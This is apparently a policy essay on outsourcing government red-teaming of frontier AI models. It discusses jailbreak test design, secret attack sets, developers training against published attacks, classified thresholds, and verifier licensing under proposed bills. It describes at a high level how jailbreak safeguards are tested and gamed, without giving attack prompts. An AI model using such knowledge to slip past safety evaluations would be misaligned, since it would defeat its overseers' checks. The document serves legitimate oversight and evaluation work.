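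Some evidence supports both halves of this objection. In the MLCommons results, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including genuine robustness and grading errors. They also suggest that the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model does well against familiar attacks but may do badly against unfamiliar ones.

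GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not AISI's, which illustrates the danger of missing new attacks. Repairs between the tests and AISI's closer access may explain part of the difference, but FAR.AI's standard also leaves out attempts to adapt an attack to the model's replies, as skilled attackers do. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure, but that failing it shows the developer has neglected defences its competitors already use. A fixed test is useful for finding poor safeguards, but passing it shouldn't be treated as proof that a model's safeguards are good.

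A cheap automated test that tries random attacks may also show experts which areas of misuse to focus on. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks did best in nearly the same areas as expert-guided attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). But this evidence comes from only two weakly defended models, and both searches used the same building blocks, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

#### Fixing the effort instead of the attacks

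The strongest reply is to standardise the hours, the grading and the report, but let testers choose their attacks. Developers can't train a model against an attack that nobody has thought of yet, and the test improves as the testers learn, so the sample specification gives most of its time to free search.

This approach has two drawbacks. Results depend on who does the testing, and the reference model only partly corrects for this. A team can also spend its 40 hours without trying very hard. A detailed log will show this, but only if someone with the right expertise reads it.

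#### Keeping part of the test secret

Another reply is to publish some of the test and keep the rest private. MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks secret, and its related safety benchmark splits more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private test set.

A secret part can also reveal whether a developer has trained for the public part. The organisers should draw both parts at random from one pool, so that they are equally difficult. Suppose two of the 50 public attacks in the sample specification work on a model, but 15 of the 50 secret ones do. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the developer has probably blocked the published attacks without fixing the weaknesses behind them.

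Secret attacks are hard to hide from the developer of a closed model. Testers can run an open-weight model, like those in the MLCommons benchmark, on their own machines. A closed model usually runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can record every prompt. A contract can forbid the developer to train on these prompts, but outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. It is safer to use each secret attack for one round of tests, then move it to the public list and write a replacement. This requires a steady supply of new attacks, which the free search can provide.

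#### Revising the test often

FAR.AI plans to revise its standard periodically as attacks and defences change. Frequent revision keeps a test relevant but makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones, since a model may score worse on version 2 only because version 2 is harder. Testers can deal with this by running both versions on the same few models and publishing the difference in scores.

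Formal standards bodies are too slow to keep a list of attacks current. ISO and IEC registered their red-teaming project about 20 months ago and have not yet published the standard. Such bodies are better suited to the parts of a specification that rarely change, such as definitions, record-keeping and the form of the report. A smaller group of testers could maintain the list of attacks separately and update it every few months without reopening the standard.

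### When the threshold is classified

A specification normally lets everyone see what counts as a pass. But the American reviews under Executive Order 14409 use a classified benchmark and threshold, so outside testers and the public cannot apply the rule.

Taylor wants the centre he helped to set up to publish a tier of tests alongside the classified process, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-made material. He cites cryptography in response to the objection that public tests would show adversaries what to evade. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and since 1995 NIST has run a programme that checks products against a published standard, FIPS 140. He argues that federal agencies could create demand for AI tests in the same way, by buying only systems that come with evidence from the public tier.

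The comparison with cryptography is only partly convincing. A cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm because its security depends on a secret key that users can change, but a test question loses much of its value once the developer has seen it. Taylor's argument therefore supports publishing the methods, the grading rules and the report format, but not every task.

With the methods public, outside testers could do much of the work without knowing the secret threshold. They would report a model's results on a public scale, such as how many steps of a simulated attack it completes at each computing budget. Officials with security clearance would then compare those results with the threshold. Before making this comparison, they would have to run the public and classified tests on the same set of models and check that both rank the models in roughly the same order. They could publish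 how well the two tests agree without revealing any classified tasks. If the agreement is poor, only cleared testers can decide which models exceed the threshold.

Testers who don't know the cut-off can't concentrate their effort on the models close to it, so they have to measure every model precisely, which is expensive. Officials could reduce the cost by publishing a second cut-off well below the secret one. A model that scores below the public cut-off would need no classified test, and an adversary would learn only that the secret cut-off is higher.

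A secret threshold also makes it hard to tell whether officials apply the same rule to everyone. Officials could add random text to the document that sets the threshold and publish a hash of the result. The random text would stop anyone from working out the threshold by hashing likely numbers. An inspector with clearance could later confirm that officials had not changed the document between one company's review and the next.

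## Handing tests to outside testers

With a common specification, a government can decide what to measure and what counts as a pass, and let outside testers do most of the testing. It then repeats some of their tests to check the results. It also tests any models that only people with secret knowledge can judge.

DualChem, a chemistry test built by the company Scale AI with CAISSI, is an early example of shared work. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, where the same process can produce something useful or something harmful. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the answers right. The best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered.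 Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

A set of questions is the easiest kind of test to hand over, because anyone who has it can run it again on the next model. Even so, Scale published DualChem 20 months after announcing its partnership with the centre. The scores also don't measure uplift directly, because a list of questions has no comparison group. Red-teaming is harder to hand over because skilled people have to spend time on every new model, but that is also why a government saves more by handing it over.

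### How much work a government can save

Suppose an agency's team can complete 26 full tests a year. It fully tests 20% of models and reviews outside testers' work on the rest, and each review costs a tenth as much as a full test. The average cost per model is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

of a full test, so the team can cover about 93 models a year (26/0.28). At the autumn's rate of 55 models a year, it would be busy only 59% of the time, which leaves enough slack to keep waiting times short.

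The saving shrinks if the reviews turn up serious errors, because the agency then has to test those models itself. Write s for the share of models that the agency tests from the start, c for the cost of a review and e for the share of reviews that lead to a full test. The cost per model becomes

s + (1 − s)(c + e)

| Share of reviews that lead to a full test | Cost per model, in full tests | Models covered a year |
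|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 72 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 54 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 38 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 26 |

At 25%, the agency falls slightly short of covering 55 models a year. At 90%, it could cover just as many by testing them all itself. The saving also shrinks when reviews take more work. If poor records force reviewers to reconstruct what the testers did, and a review takes 30% as much work as a full test, the team can cover only 59 models even when it finds no errors.

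These figures include only the errors that reviewers find. An agency that carelessly approved every report would also appear to cover 93 models, so agencies need the full retests to check how well their reviews catch errors.

### Which models to keep and which to check

The agency has to divide its full tests between models that require secret knowledge and random checks on outside testers. Out of 100 models, it might keep ten because judging them depends on intelligence about a foreign weapons programme. Outside testers would take the other 90, and the agency would retest ten of those at random, so each outside test would have a one in nine chance of a retest. If a tester did three tests badly in a year, the agency would have about a 30% chance of retesting at least one of them. With ten bad tests, the chance rises to 69%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a tester who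 is always careless than one who is occasionally careless.

The agency should choose which ten tests to repeat only after the outside testers have submitted their reports, so that nobody knows in advance which tests will be checked. It should also retest models that score close to the threshold, where a small error could change the decision. Two honest teams can get quite different results by chance, so one retest can expose a team that barely tried, but not one that did slightly less than it should have.

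Retests also take time. A two-week outside test followed by a two-week retest would take 28 days of a 30-day window. The agency could run its retest at the same time as the outside test, or wait until after the release. A retest after release can't change the product before launch, but the agency can still use it to decide whether to trust that tester next time.

### Five ways to organise outside testing

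The main proposals differ in who controls the money, the choice of tester and the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees classified material | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer, from the licensed organisations | Mainly officials | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
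| Federally funded research centres | The federal government | The Defense Department | The centres and cleared agencies | The developer, after cleared agencies have classified the model |
| Independent clearinghouse | Developers, through a shared fee | The clearinghouse | Left open | Left open |
| Developers' own choice | The developer | The developer | Officials, and any tester who has clearance | The developer |
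| California's law | Developers pay for their own tests, and the state pays for its checks | The developer | Federal officials | The developer |

#### Licensed verifiers

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to make CAISSI permanent, introduced a broader bill in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves its strictest rules for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

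An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Once hired, a licensed verifier reports at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check earlier findings, but a licensed verifier, not the government, would carry them out.

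King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful because a cyber test can go out of date within months. But the verifier assesses the company's whole approach to catastrophic risk and doesn't have to red-team each model, so a single report could cover several releases. A verifier must send a further report within seven days if it concludes that a change has made its earlier findings invalid, but this depends on the verifier noticing the change.

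The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the bill won't cover those models.

Anthropic has proposed a looser system. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on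 the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, called the draft bill a translation of the company's published ideas that omits some of what the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that would not settle the question of licences.

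#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the NSA's director both help set the classified standard and apply it, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

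This is the best of the five arrangements for tests that need secret knowledge, but the centres depend on the government for income, so they are better protected from pressure by companies than by officials. The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor adds time and cost, which matters when the whole review is limited to 30 days.

#### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a new federal body, which would charge a fee to developers that opt in. It would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to companies, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. But because the fee is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its auditors could stop paying. Congress could solve this by making the fee compulsory. The four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation,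 funding and assignment, but not classified material or decisions on release.

#### Developers' own choice

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test a model's robustness with their own methods, including jailbreaks. They can also provide expertise that the developer's staff lacks.

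A government that wants to rely on outside red-teaming needs assessors who use their own methods. Repeating a developer's tests is useful, and the Forum says it often uncovers mistakes in the original work, but it won't reveal an attack the developer never thought of. Extra staff improve the developer's own testing but don't provide an independent check. Under the Forum's approach, developers also decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply those outsiders test.

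Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to publish a timetable for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

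These dates make an accord that the companies signed in September somewhat more concrete, but the promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor must test, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

#### California's law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that state bodies can check. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California is also among the governments that want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what auditors do, as News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’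 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

A state can act while Congress is still debating, but it can't apply a classified federal benchmark. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, prefers uniform standards to different rules in fifty states, according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Uniform rules would spare developers from repeating similar audits. But the bill doesn't delay its override of state laws, and federal verification would take many months to begin, so there could temporarily be less outside checking than before.

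### Whether models should need approval

None of these arrangements requires a model to pass an outside test before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the law should require this. Every developer of a frontier model would need an independent assessment of whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

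Sexton considers giving the testing to either CAISSI or licensed verifiers. CAISSI could use classified information more easily than a private company could, but government agencies can be slow, and the White House might misuse direct control over releases. Licensed verifiers could be quicker and less political, but the developers would pay them. Either way, he wants CAISSI to have at least $100 million a year.

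He also criticises the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days, then issue a renewable 90-day order with written reasons. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the first order. The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make it harder to repeat the Fable 5 directive.

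Anthropic's draft would make it even harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and Hashim explains that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

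If the law required approval before release, a testing backlog at an agency working close to its limit could delay launches for months. Outside testers could make approval practical by adding capacity. The law would still need a deadline for each decision and a rule for what happens if the testers miss it. Releasing the model automatically would give developers a reason to delay the test, but holding it back would penalize them for the government's lack of staff.

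Congress has not chosen between these options. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking for testing sites at CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also want universities, research organisations and qualified companies to take part in testing.

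### Objections and replies

#### Developers would pay their own testers

Sexton warns that verifiers who depend on developers for their income could approve developers' work without properly checking it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects the problem to be worse without licences, because auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Both bills allow developers to pay for audits but forbid payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a tester will still hope for another contract next year. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unsound.

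Whether that threat works depends on how often the government checks. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million, and a critical report makes the tester 30 percentage points more likely to lose it. Reporting honestly then costs the tester $600,000 on average. If the agency retests one report in nine and always recognises a lenient one, the penalty must exceed $5.4 million to make leniency unprofitable. Losing one contract wouldn't be enough, but losing a licence could be if the tester has several clients.

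The licence is especially important under the FRONTIER Act because the Act protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A clearinghouse more directly prevents developers from rewarding lenient testers, because developers don't choose who tests their models.

#### Testers depend on developers' goodwill

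Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. CyberScoop reports that nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can say, although they may publish some findings, including those about potentially catastrophic risks. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI welcomes what companies are doing but says goodwill isn't enough.

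A legal right of access would remove much of this dependence. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, with fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse. Verifiers would also have to report anything that limited their work. But these rights would apply only at very large developers, so testers would still need an invitation from a smaller company, even if its model were equally dangerous.

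#### Testers have ties to the companies

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing testers are too close to the leading developers. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

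METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to testing models. Excluding them all would remove many of the best testers. A better rule would require testers to disclose their ties and bar them from testing models made by companies they are close to. An unconnected team can then repeat the test to check whether the result holds up.

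Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That would replace friendly ties between testers and developers with rivalry, which gives testers a reason to exaggerate what they find.

#### There are too few experts

The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. If outside testers hire the same specialists that governments need, handing tests to them will not relieve the shortage.

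The sample specification allows up to 400 hours of free search for each model. At that rate, outsiders testing 74 of the 93 models would need about 30,000 hours a year, or roughly 16 people working full time. Covering cyber, biological and chemical misuse would take about 50 people and cost about $18 million. Planning, grading and building tests would add a good deal to that, but the total would still be small for an industry in which each very large developer spends billions of dollars a year.

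Funding is therefore easier to find than staff. Private testers can pay more than the government's salary scale allows, and the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. The senators' plan would also bring in the national laboratories, whose scientists already work on dangerous subjects. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers.

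#### Access may produce no evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access companies have promised. An auditor could spend months reading a company's policies and interviewing its staff without learning how hard the product is to misuse.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully solve this. Its annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. In a separate assessment, the verifier has to go further and judge whether the safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but not how much good a model will do, so two honest verifiers could draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

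The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by including a standard red-team test, with full records, in the minimum requirements that the bill orders for assessments. Every report would then contain some evidence that others could check, even if they disagreed with the verifier's overall judgement.

#### Licensing could become the new bottleneck

Someone has to judge which testers are competent, and the people who can do that are the ones the government needs for its own tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one is licensed, but if none is licensed, they never have to hire one. If the rules take the full 180 days, the first assessment might not start until 18 months after the bill becomes law.

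One great advantage of licensing over testing is that the agency examines each tester once instead of examining every model. If licensing a tester takes as much work as three full tests, and each yearly check after that takes as much as one, licensing four testers would use 12 of the agency's 26 tests in the first year. The remaining 14 would cover 50 models instead of 93, slightly too few for the autumn's rate of releases. From the second year, the agency could cover about 79.

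Anthropic's draft avoids the delay by letting evaluators certify themselves, but the agency would then have to find the incompetent ones through its reviews. If half of those reviews led to a full test, the agency could cover only 38 models a year. A temporary licence would be a better way to start quickly. New testers could begin work after a short examination, and the agency could retest more of the models they test until they have a track record.
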